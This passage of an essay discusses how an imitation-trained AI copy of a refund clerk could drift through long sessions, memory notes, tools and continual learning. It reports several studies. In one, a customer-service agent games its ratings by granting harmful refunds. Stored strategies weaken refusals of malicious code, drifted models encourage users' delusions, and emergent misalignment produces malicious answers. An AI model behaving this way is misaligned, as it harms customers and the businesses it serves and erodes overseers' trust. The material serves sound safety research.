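Long working sessions also change the behaviour of models that have no character to play. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors, mostly of programming. They paused a session, made a temporary copy and asked the model an unrelated question there, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. A model that claimed no preference in a fresh chat might choose Python after hours of debugging and explain why.

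On one representative session, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual assistant. The baseline was the same model after meaningless filler text of equal length, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Text from an unrelated session had about as much effect as the real history. Coding tools often summarise a long session to free up space, but summarising did not reliably restore the usual manner. One short reminder did, though control tests suggest that almost any similar interruption might have helped.

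Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of change inside three open models in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They had each model play up to 275 roles and averaged its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it writes. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for its ordinary behaviour as an assistant. This gives a direction in activation space, and the model's position along it shows how far the model is from its usual character.

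Researchers ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, each up to 15 turns long, with another AI playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own awareness. In separate case studies, models that had drifted encouraged a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts.

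The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell along the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The drift therefore seems to be mostly a response to what the user has just written, rather than an effect of the conversation's length. Letters from grieving customers may test the clerk's copy better than a much larger number of ordinary letters.

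Lu and colleagues could also prevent much of the drift. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is a floor taken from the model's typical values, they replaced $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

This does nothing while the model is above the floor, and raises it back to the floor when it falls below. Applied at several layers, it cut harmful replies to a set of manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. An owner might look for a similar direction that represents the clerk. But the clerk writes differently to a widow than to a man with a broken toaster, and a floor strict enough to stop the copy drifting might also stop it from adapting to each reader as she does.

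These studies test fictional characters or the assistant persona that companies train into their models, not resemblance to a real, named person. But they do show that a model can change noticeably during ordinary use even when its parameters are fixed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model talking to itself drifted significantly within just eight rounds. This is relevant to a copy that runs 100 times faster than a human, because only other software can keep up with it in conversation.

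Retrieval avoids some of these effects by keeping the input short. Everything then depends on which parts of the past go into it.

### How notes make mistakes last

Suppose the copy always looks up the most recent similar case. If the copy decided that case as the clerk would have, it slips this time with probability 0.02. If the earlier decision was a slip, the copy repeats it with probability 0.9. In the long run, the share of wrong decisions $p$ settles where

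$$p = 0.02\,(1 - p) + 0.9\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.02}{0.12} \approx 0.17$$

A copy that would be wrong once in 50 cases when it has good precedents is now wrong once in six. If a reviewer rejected nine in ten of the wrong notes and none of the right ones before the program stored them, the copy would be wrong less than once in 25 cases.

These numbers are invented, but Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern. They started each agent with 100 to 180 notes, gave it between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks, and varied what it was allowed to store. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed successfully.

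| What the agent added to its notes | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only what an AI reviewer accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only what passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

For hospital records and driving, storing everything was clearly worse than storing nothing. The AI reviewer helped a great deal with hospital records, but in driving it let through so many bad examples that the agent did worse than if it had never added a note. Most refund decisions have no correct answer to check against. The nearest substitute is the clerk's own opinion, which she can give only at human speed.

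*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines safety instead of accuracy, and uses the word *misevolution* for harm that arises when an agent improves itself. In one experiment, an agent built on a large open coding model worked on a standard set of programming tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies to reuse. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the time without the strategies in its input and 54.4% of the time with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of this change may come from having any extra text in the input, because the researchers compared the agent only with and without the strategies, but an owner who turned on this kind of memory would get the whole change whatever its cause.

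In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent served simulated customers for 100 rounds and kept notes on its actions and the ratings they received. It behaved well until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and by round 60 its safety score had collapsed. The researchers tested it on only ten questions at a time, so exactly how the score fell is uncertain. But they also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which the notes described a shortcut that had worked well before. In more than 60% of these cases, leading models took an action that served the rating and harmed the customer or the business. Without the notes, none of the models ever did so.

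A human clerk could learn the same bad lesson from the same rating, and a faithful copy of her would then learn it too. The experiment can't show whether a copy would draw the same lessons from experience as its original, since there was no original to compare it with.

Accurate notes can also cause harm. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant in a medical office that keeps notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication. The assistant retrieves the notes because they are similar to the question, and it includes the first patient's details in its reply.

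To measure how this risk grows, the researchers fed agents long streams of office messages and froze the notebook after every 200. Each time, they asked the same 40 questions without letting the agent store them, and put the same questions to an identical agent that had no notebook. They counted a violation only if the agent with notes gave an unsafe answer, the other agent gave a safe one, and they could trace the unsafe content to the notes. In two simulated offices, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for notebooks that searched the whole past, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favoured recent notes. Ordinary rates would be lower, because the questions had been picked for causing trouble in a pilot run, but rates rose in the same way on randomly chosen questions. They also rose when the researchers shuffled the messages, so the cause is mainly what builds up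 in the notebook, not the order of the messages.

Summaries can also introduce claims that appear in none of the original messages. In one of their examples, two emails set severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. A summary turned this into a range for European staff, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the strength of a stored preference can shift when a program summarises its own summaries. In the clerk's notebook, a customer described as a little impatient could become "rude" after one round of summarising and "hostile" after the next. The clerk would never have thought of him that way, but the copy would read that description every time he wrote.

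### What a tool changes

A tool is a program that the copy can use by writing text in an agreed form. Suppose the copy is writing a letter about a refund for a washing machine that cost £640 and failed seven months into a two-year guarantee, and the company refunds the share of the price that matches the unused months. The copy writes a request to a calculator for 640 × 17 ÷ 24. A program outside the network recognises the request, pauses the copy, does the calculation and adds the result, 453.33, to the copy's input. The copy then continues writing. It will probably put the number in the letter, but it could still ignore or misread it.

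Even a tool as harmless as a calculator can change how the copy treats people. It makes the copy more accurate than the clerk is at mental arithmetic. But if she has always done these sums in her head and rounded up generously, she would have given her customer £460. Her record contains no cases that show whether she would still have rounded up with the exact figure on her screen.

With a search engine, the copy can check whether a model of washing machine has a known fault. It can also check whether a customer posted holiday photographs in the week he said he lost his job, though the woman it imitates would never have looked. Searching also exposes the copy to text written by strangers, some of it false and some possibly written to manipulate AI systems.

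A code interpreter runs any program the copy writes. The clerk answers 50 letters a day, while a copy of her with an interpreter can write a rule for refunds and apply it to 10,000 letters in a minute. It also applies any mistake in the rule to all of those letters. If the clerk can't program, it is hard to say what she would have done with this tool.

The KL divergence can't distinguish good uses of an interpreter from bad ones. The clerk never used one, so $\mathrm{KL}(\text{copy}\,\|\,\text{person})$ is infinite if the copy has any chance of using it, whether to add up a column of figures or to delete the customer database. Because the record has no examples of a new tool being used, how the copy uses it depends on how it generalises from everything else it has learned.

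Notes can also affect how a model uses its tools. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's personality, such as that the user was impatient or careful with money. The notes affected the settings the models chose for their tools, even in tasks where these traits should have made no difference. The rate of worsened settings was between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the notes were neutral. The 105 scenarios were a stress test refined over several rounds, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. But this kind of error would be hard to notice in a copy of the clerk, because its letters might sound just like the clerk's even when it paid out the wrong amounts.

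### Recording people with the tool

An owner can fill part of this gap by recording people as they use the tool. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, did this at OpenAI with a text-only web browser. The model receives a written summary that includes the question and the visible part of the current page. It replies with one of a few commands, such as to search, follow a link, quote a passage, scroll or stop. After each command it receives a new summary, which is its only memory of the earlier steps. Contractors had the same information and commands on an ordinary graphical screen, and recorded around 6,000 sessions in which they looked things up to answer a question. The researchers then trained GPT-3, a general language model, to issue the commands the contractors had issued.

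GPT-3 needed the recordings of people browsing the web partly to learn what a valid command looked like. Current models can often use a tool after reading a description of it, so this reason matters less now. But the recordings also show people's judgement, such as which websites they trust and when they decide they have read enough. A copy could learn these habits from recordings of the person it imitates.

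Teaching a model to use a tool the way one person does would take many recordings of that person. At 15 minutes each, 6,000 sessions would take one person 1,500 hours, most of a working year, for a single tool. WebGPT could divide the work among many contractors because it was not meant to resemble any one of them. In WebGPT, doubling the number of demonstrations improved the answers by the equivalent of winning about 53% of comparisons against the model trained on half as many.

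Even with all these demonstrations, WebGPT behaved differently on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Its training questions came mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, but the researchers also tested it on questions designed to attract popular misconceptions. Plain GPT-3, prompted to be cautious, declined to comment on 49% of these, while WebGPT almost always answered. WebGPT was truthful more often overall, but it sometimes relied on very poor sources, and one answer claimed that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The browser may not be the only cause of the change, because the researchers also had another model pick the best of 64 answers. Whatever the cause, this would be a large change in a copy of a person, because someone who admits not knowing is much more trustworthy than someone who repeats whatever turns up in a search.

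Attaching the tool to a finished copy avoids the year of recording, but the training data then contains none of the original's habits with the tool. Shao and colleagues tested tool use without demonstrations in general models, which wrote their own tools and saved them for later. Each of 25 cases began with a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive. The next task looked the same but contained a trap, such as an archive that would write files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 65.5%. The causes included insecure tools and careless use of sound ones. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

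They also hid malicious code in eight popular open-source projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time. No human programmers did these tasks, so the results don't show whether a copy of a careful programmer would do better. But they suggest that an owner should not expect a copy to be cautious automatically when it gets a tool that its original never used.

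### Safeguards and what they cost

Because these aids leave the parameters fixed, people can inspect and reverse them more easily than a change inside the network. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends keeping stored memory minimal by default and letting people review and revoke it. The simplest way to make it reviewable is to keep every note in plain language, so that the clerk can read and correct what her copy has written.

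She would not have time to read every note. A copy that runs at 100 times human speed and answers 50 letters in each of its days produces 5,000 notes in one of hers. At one minute per note, she can read only 480 in an eight-hour day. Reading them would also miss harm like that in the diabetes example, where each note was accurate but the program retrieved one for the wrong patient.

An automatic check during retrieval can catch more of these cases. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that examines the new message and the retrieved notes before the agent writes anything. It caught 97% and 98% of violations in their two simulated offices, but its overall scores imply that about half of its alarms were false. Each false alarm removes a note the copy could have used or takes up someone's attention. A simpler measure is to tell the model that its notes are for reference only and that it must decide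 for itself. In the coding experiment by Shao and colleagues, this raised refusals of malicious requests from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the 99.4% without notes.

Deleting notes works well only with a good judge of which ones to remove. Xiong and colleagues deleted notes that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against the correct answers, success on hospital records rose from 38.9% to 42.7% with a smaller notebook. When an AI reviewer judged the results, success at identifying network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the reviewer sometimes deleted useful notes.

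Traces of a bad note may also remain after it is deleted. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that bad content can spread through a memory and survive attempts to clean it up. Before anyone finds the note about the well-rated refund, the copy may have followed it in forty other cases and written a note about each. Restoring a version of the notebook saved before the mistake removes all forty notes, but it also removes everything useful written since, and it can't recover refunds the company has already paid.

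Limited permissions reduce the damage that a bad decision can do. WebGPT could send searches and follow existing links, but it could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a convincing source for its own answer. Further training might then reward this even though no demonstrator had ever done it. The clerk's employer could let the copy read orders but not change them, and issue refunds of up to £100 without approval. Waiting for a person to approve larger refunds would take away much of the benefit of speed. Permitted actions can also do harm, since even a copy that can only search the web could put a customer's name and illness into a search.

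The owner should also give the same test letters to the working copy and a fresh copy from time to time, and compare their answers. The fresh copy has the same parameters but an empty notebook. The working copy should answer in a temporary branch, as in the experiments by Ding and by Al-Tawaha and their colleagues, so that the test doesn't become part of its memory. *SPASM* (2026) offers a way to automate part of this comparison, by measuring the distance between the embeddings of a simulated person's current answers and those of its answers before a conversation began. But embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic, so a letter that grants a refund can be close to one that politely refuses it.

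The two copies can differ for good reason. The working copy should treat a customer differently if its notes show that he has sent the same story three times. It therefore helps to include some test letters for which the notes are irrelevant, because any consistent difference there is drift. Detecting small changes takes many letters. A tester needs about 2,300 for each copy to detect a rise in wrong decisions from 1% to 2% with reasonable confidence. Running them takes little computing, but someone still has to establish which decisions are wrong. If imitation training left a fault in the parameters, both copies have it and comparing them won't reveal it, so the clerk herself has to answer some of the letters too.

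## Letting the copy learn

Suppose the company starts selling in Norway, and the clerk spends two years studying Norwegian consumer law. Besides adding to her notes, she learns to notice things in a letter that she would once have missed, and each new statute takes her less time than the last. *Continual learning* is this kind of lasting growth in knowledge and skill while a system is in use. A copy with fixed parameters can keep the statutes in its notebook, but Byrnes and Wyeth disagree about whether any imitator could learn the subject as she did.

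### An imitator that goes on training

Byrnes argued that Wyeth's plan has a problem whether or not the copy's parameters keep changing. If they stay fixed, the copy remains an imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitators still covers it. But it can't grow as the person does, and Byrnes thinks it would lose enough capability to ruin the plan. If some other process keeps changing the parameters, the copy can grow, but that process also shapes it. Cohen and Hutter's case relies on training that optimises for imitation, so it gives no assurance about a system that has since had many updates for some other objective.

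His example is the video game Pac-Man, in which a player can earn points by eating ghosts. A program is trained to imitate people who were always kind to the ghosts, then trained further by RL with the score as its reward. If it starts with a 1% chance of eating a ghost when it could, and each round of RL doubles the odds, it eats the ghost 56% of the time after seven rounds and 99% of the time after fourteen. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because the score doesn't count kindness and a player who spares ghosts earns fewer points. A copy of the clerk rewarded for closing cases quickly could become less patient than she is in the same way.

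The example works because the score conflicts directly with what the players cared about, which wouldn't be true of every learning process. Wyeth says he never meant to add a second objective to a finished imitator. He wants the AI to imitate a person well enough over long periods to include her learning, so that the copy learns because she would have, and in the same way. Byrnes doubts that imitation can do this.

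### Why Byrnes thinks an imitator can't copy learning

Byrnes made his case at length in March 2026, starting from systems that plainly learn, such as the human brain and AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. These systems can begin with almost no skill and become experts, use what they learn to learn more, and work out things nobody has shown them. He argues that no system of notes could replace the twenty years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

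His main example is a *deep Q-network*, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. Its network takes in the screen $s$ and estimates, for each possible action $a$, the points that will follow. After a move, the program adjusts the network's weights $w$ (another name for its parameters) to shrink the error

$$\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_w(s', a') - Q_w(s, a)\Big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the number of points just earned, $s'$ is the next screen, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Each estimate moves toward the points just earned plus the estimate for the next screen. The network plays almost at random at first and keeps improving over a million of these steps.

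Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trains on a record of that whole process and learns to predict each move. Its developers then freeze its weights and have it produce the next ten million moves. Byrnes agrees that imitating a learner as it is at one moment is easy. But he doesn't expect the frozen transformer to keep improving until it plays far better than anything in the record, as a real learner might.

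Byrnes's reason concerns the *hypothesis space*, the set of explanations a learner can choose from. An ideal predictor would search every possible computer program. One of these is the deep Q-network, including its rule for changing weights, so with enough data the predictor would converge on that program and forecast its future learning correctly. But no real computer could run such a predictor. Training a transformer searches only the possible settings of its own weights for the one that best fits the data. To continue the Q-network's learning, the frozen transformer would have to hold that network's weights in its activations and revise them correctly millions of times. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, which is no longer imitation learning.

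In the human case, he thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate how Joe learns, at least not well enough to show Joe spending years building a field that doesn't exist yet.

Several people who replied to Byrnes blamed the transformer rather than imitation. A single pass through a transformer with 60 layers allows only about 60 learning steps in sequence, however long the input is. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from step to step, doesn't have this limit. One commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the commenter reported that the network kept learning correctly until step 100. This is a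 real case of imitated learning, but a very small one, since the algorithm only tracks a count and an average for each machine. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with an enormous state could in principle imitate a large learner, but he doubts that training would ever produce such a network or that anyone could afford to run it.

Byrnes is also unconvinced by published attempts to train transformers on the learning histories of RL systems. Someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game opponent, and then wins on their own second try, has learned the opponent's weak point but has not become a better learner. Byrnes proposes cutting off the learning history well before the RL system reaches its best performance and checking whether the transformer passes that level. A commenter offered one paper as a counterexample but later agreed that he had misread its graph.

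### A model that has never met linear algebra

Another thought experiment by Byrnes tests whether a long input can replace learning. A developer removes linear algebra, and everything derived from it, from a model's training data. The developer then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks into the model's input and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

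The concepts of linear algebra depend on one another. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors, and the sentence that explains matrices relies on other unfamiliar terms. A student's brain changes over weeks of study, so a page that baffled her in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model's weights stay fixed while it reads the same textbooks, so each time it produces a word, it has to make sense of them from scratch in one pass through its layers. The notes it has written don't help, because the next pass has to make sense of those from scratch too, just as a student given her own later notes on the first day would still need the weeks of study.

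One commenter replied that generated text removes the limit on serial steps. Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, but each word the model writes goes back in at the bottom. Ten thousand words of reasoning in a 60-layer model therefore allow up to 600,000 sequential steps instead of 60. The model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to its own lower layers. The activations at the end of that explanation might then hold the new concept in a form that every later word could use. The commenter thought RL could teach a model to write such explanations, and to try another when one didn't help.

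Byrnes answered that the books presumably contain good explanations already, and that no text could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that had not been trained on the subject. Each token also carries little information from the top layer back to the bottom, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, although each layer can still read its own stored activations from earlier passes.

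I think the commenter's reply refutes the strict claim that too few steps are available, but doesn't show that a model could learn to use the extra steps well. Byrnes and the commenter agree that current models would fail the test, but disagree about whether larger ones trained the same way would pass. Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the experiment, which would require training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered data.

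A frozen copy might still be able to do a lot without passing it. Byrnes points out that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do a day's programming in an unfamiliar project without learning anything new. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the state of the field, says that language models are still weak at building one piece of learning on another, but that they have recently appeared to reach new insights anyway. So a copy built on a general model may already know Norwegian consumer law. But the clerk didn't know it, so her record can't show how she would use it.

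### Imitating the way a person learns

Wyeth's answer to the March argument is to let the weights change, and to use imitation to choose how they change. One way to write this is to give the copy weights $w_t$ that vary over time, and a learning rule $U$ with parameters $\phi$ of its own:

$$w_{t+1} = U_\phi(w_t, h_t), \qquad L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{w_t}(a_t \mid h_t)$$

An inner process uses a learning rule to revise the copy's weights after each experience. The outer loop is ordinary imitation training, except that it adjusts the learning rule. If the record covers two years in which a clerk studied law, a rule gets a low loss only if the weights it produces for the second year predict what she did that year. Once the copy is in use, the inner process keeps running without her involvement.

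Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, if the designer can write down a family of learning algorithms that includes one like the person's. Wyeth accepts that a designer would need a very good continual learning algorithm to start with, but he thinks the learned inner process could be weaker than that algorithm and still be good enough for his purposes. He also suspects that current methods may need only modest changes, such as occasionally training a model on its own reasoning.

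The lack of data on how the clerk learns would be a serious obstacle. Ten years of her work might include only two occasions when she mastered a new subject. A designer could first fit the rule to thousands of people and then adjust it to her, but it might capture how people learn in general and miss what is particular to her.

Her values might be even harder to preserve. Byrnes thinks that human learning is broadly a form of RL. If so, what a person comes to care about depends partly on what her brain finds rewarding, which her record shows only indirectly. If the learning rule made the copy slightly less moved by other people's distress, the copy could match her closely for months of subjective time and still become noticeably colder after ten subjective years, which take about five weeks at 100 times human speed.

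The writer gwern has suggested a different method, in which the model writes out its own search as text. A Go board has 361 points, so a model can describe a position and its estimate of each possible move in several hundred tokens. An input of 200,000 tokens holds about 200 such positions, enough for 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model writes these out, evaluates the resulting positions, and uses the results to improve its estimates for the first position. It might rate the fourth move slightly higher than before, for example. A training step then teaches it to give the improved estimates immediately, and the process repeats with another position.

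Byrnes did not particularly object to this. It changes the weights as the system runs, which he had said some part of the system must do. But the updates now train the system to win at Go. That causes no trouble in Go, where the rules define winning, but no rules define a good answer to a grieving customer. The copy would have to score the letters it imagines using its imitation of the clerk's judgement, and would then train itself on any mistakes in that imitation.

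### A test with chess

Byrnes proposed a test to clarify the disagreement. AlphaZero would train on chess by self-play until it reached an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a human grandmaster, and then stop. A transformer would be given as much of the record of AlphaZero's rise from 0 to 2500 as it needed. The question is whether the transformer could then reach 3500 by extrapolating the improvement, without self-play or changes to its weights.

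A player rated $D$ points below an opponent has an expected score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

Against a 3500-rated opponent, the 2500-rated player would have an expected score of about 0.003 per game, equivalent to one draw in every 160 games or so and losses in the rest. The transformer would have to close that 1,000-point gap even though its training includes no chess at the higher level.

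Byrnes feels very strongly that it could not. Wyeth at first agreed that the claim was certainly false. Byrnes then asked why Wyeth still expected imitation to capture how people work out new science over months and years, since the two cases seemed alike. Wyeth replied that he had not realised the question was about future imitation systems, and that those would succeed. He said they might need something like gwern's method, and would need the same chess simulator and about as many practice games as AlphaZero, but not its particular way of searching and training. Byrnes still expects imitation to fail in both cases.

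Byrnes and Wyeth end up discussing different tests. Byrnes ruled out self-play and weight changes, whereas Wyeth's system would play a vast number of chess games and might change its weights as it went. If it reached a rating of 3500, this would not refute Byrnes's claim about a frozen model. It would show that imitation had produced a learner, which Wyeth's plan needs. But it wouldn't show whether a person's values survive the learning, because chess has a fixed goal.

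### Predicting the expert instead of making one

A designer may be able to get the benefit of learning without the copy learning anything, by asking it to predict what the clerk would write after ten more years of study. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this kind of request for a model that predicts the world in general. The user tells the model that a researcher has started a project and asks for the results a year later. To answer well, the model has to estimate how the researcher's thinking would have changed over that year, but it doesn't have to go through each day.

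This is easiest when other people have already learned what the copy needs to learn. A model has trained on writing by many specialists in consumer law, so it can guess how the clerk would write as one of them. It has no such examples for a field that nobody has developed, so Byrnes's objection applies in full there.

The model may also respond to a future date by predicting text from an alternative present, as Hubinger and colleagues suspected the models of the time did. When they told GPT-3.5 to write from a later date, it still tended to use "today" for the actual present. A related model often classified news articles as fake if they were dated after 2022, though it sometimes classified an article dated 2050 as fake and the same article dated 2100 as real. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on texts in the order people wrote them, or marking each text with its true date and source,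 so that a user can ask for a later date in a form the model has learned to treat as reliable.

The wording of a request also affects what a model writes. Given only the title of a paper promising a full solution to AI alignment, GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution existed. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote the opening of a confident report. The second text matched the request better, but it didn't necessarily contain the model's best ideas, since text that sounds like a great expert may contain nothing its writer doesn't already know.

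A major worry is that a request for sufficiently impressive work will make the model predict an AI author. An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the existence of a hidden, hostile AI that could fake any document. If the chance of a human producing the requested work is 0.01, the probability that the hidden AI wrote it is about 9%. If the chance of a human producing it is only 0.0001, that probability rises to about 91%. The model could be dangerous without being highly intelligent, because even a rough guess at what a hostile AI would write could mislead a reader.

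A user can't avoid this by asking for one year of research at a time and feeding each answer into the next request. A year's research is less likely to appear overnight than after a year, so each round makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking for no more than the model can do. They put the approach's upper limit at roughly what a group of highly capable people could achieve in about five years under ideal conditions.

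A model trained only on the clerk's record might be less likely to attribute the text to an AI author, but it would also have much less information about how ten years of legal study change someone. A perfect prediction would also include any cynicism those years would have caused.

### Moving lessons into the parameters

Developers already have ways of turning what a model reads into changes to its weights. One is *context distillation*. The model answers questions with a document in its input, and training then adjusts a version without the document until it gives similar answers. For a document $c$, question $x$ and answer $y$, the training minimises

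$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\theta_c$ are the new parameters. This normally takes a separate training run for each document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to produce the change directly. It takes in a document and outputs a *LoRA adapter*, a small correction to the main model's weights. The adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + \alpha BA$, where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 needs about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

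In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long document, converted the document into an adapter, and asked the model for the number without showing it the text. They had trained the converter on passages of at most 256 tokens, but recall stayed nearly perfect for documents of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the length the main model could accept. On SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension, the adapted model achieved 82.5% of the score that the same model got with the passage in front of it. The conversion took less than a second.

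That experiment used a model with about two billion parameters. *Internalizer* (2026) extends the idea to a model with 284 billion parameters and documents of up to 4,096 tokens. In a test on unseen documents, the adapted model was given the correct text up to each point and had to predict the next token. Its first choice was right 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points higher than without the adapter. The developers describe the system as unfinished and a basis for further work.

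These results show that a system can absorb facts quickly, but they don't answer Byrnes, who doesn't count *Doc-to-LoRA* as an example of the learning he means. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a document as it already would with the document in its input. If the model can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook in its input, the adapter will preserve its confusion. The same property is reassuring about values, because if a copy stays kind with a law book in its input, the adapter is trained to reproduce kind answers. However, these scores don't show whether the adapter loses some of that kindness along with the missing accuracy.

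*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to teach skills. A teacher version of the model receives a question with an expert's worked answer, while a student version receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's. In one test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% with the worked answers. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's solutions and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the teacher wasn't only copying the expert's answers.

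They then taught one model three skills in turn: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. The model kept all three with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' answers, each skill declined once training on the next began. On the tool task, ordinary fine-tuning also left the model further from its starting point than the teacher was, with a KL divergence of 1.26 compared with the teacher's 0.68.

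Self-distillation is attractive for a copy because the student learns from its own attempts, corrected by a better-informed version of itself. If a Norwegian lawyer supplied the worked answers, the copy might learn the law while keeping the clerk's way of writing to people. However, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to RL with a reward inferred from the demonstration. That would put the copy on the side of Byrnes's dilemma where the argument for pure imitators no longer applies. The teacher's weights in their method are also a running average of the student's recent weights. If the copy's character shifts a little during one lesson, the teacher for the next lesson shifts too, and nothing in the method pulls either back toward the clerk.

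Keeping three skills is also much less than twenty years of growth. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) attributes the claim of near-seamless continual learning to the method's developers, and notes that distillation generally needs a stronger teacher to improve the student. Here the teacher's advantage comes from an expert's answer, which won't exist for an unsolved problem. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reaches a similar view of the wider field. Large models trained on varied data forget much less than the small networks in earlier research, but learning one subject still doesn't reliably help them learn the next one faster. Byrnes counts self-distillation as continual learning in form, because it keeps changing the weights, but he doesn't believe that a closed group of language models could use it to invent useful new concepts and absorb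 them.

### When a narrow lesson changes everything else

Even when a model learns a lesson as intended, its behaviour can change in unrelated areas. In the best-known case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

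In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why the damage from training on a narrow task is broad but uneven, so that a model may behave badly on some questions and normally on others. They varied the learning schedule for one such task, looking for a way to teach it equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example. Training changed the model's activations on the narrow task and on unrelated questions in considerably overlapping ways. This suggests that learning the task and causing the side effects are partly the same change inside the network, which would make it difficult to keep one and remove the other.

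They also found that a model's activations before the narrow training could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. A tester might use this to decide which of the clerk's habits to check first. Because the damage is uneven, checking a few habits at random could easily miss it.

Research on emergent misalignment mostly uses lessons that involve doing something wrong, whereas learning consumer law does not. But a copy learning on the job would get both harmless and harmful lessons. It might train on a month of letters in which it had wrongly refused refunds, and become harsher with customers who wanted something else.

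An owner can reduce the danger by keeping the old weights, training a separate version, and using it only after it has been tested. Testing each version limits how often the copy can learn. If a copy running at 100 times human speed updated its weights once per subjective day, it would produce 100 new versions every calendar day. Noticing a rise in wrong decisions from 1% to 2% takes 2,300 test letters per version, so someone would have to grade 230,000 letters a day. Updating once per subjective year would mean one new version every three or four days, but the copy would have to rely on its notebook for anything new between updates.

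## Structured deliberation by one copy or many

Instead of retraining the copy, its owner can use more computing power on each answer. People do something similar when they sleep on a decision or call a meeting. A copy can reread its work within seconds and meet with thousands of other copies.

### One copy that criticises its own drafts

Suppose the clerk's copy has to answer a complicated complaint. It first writes a draft. A program then starts a second run, giving the copy only the complaint, the draft and a request to find what is wrong with the draft. In a third run, the copy reads the complaint, the draft and the criticism, and writes a new version. Although all three runs use the same weights, the method can help because people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to avoid making it, and the reviewing run starts without the attachment a person can form to a draft while writing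 it.

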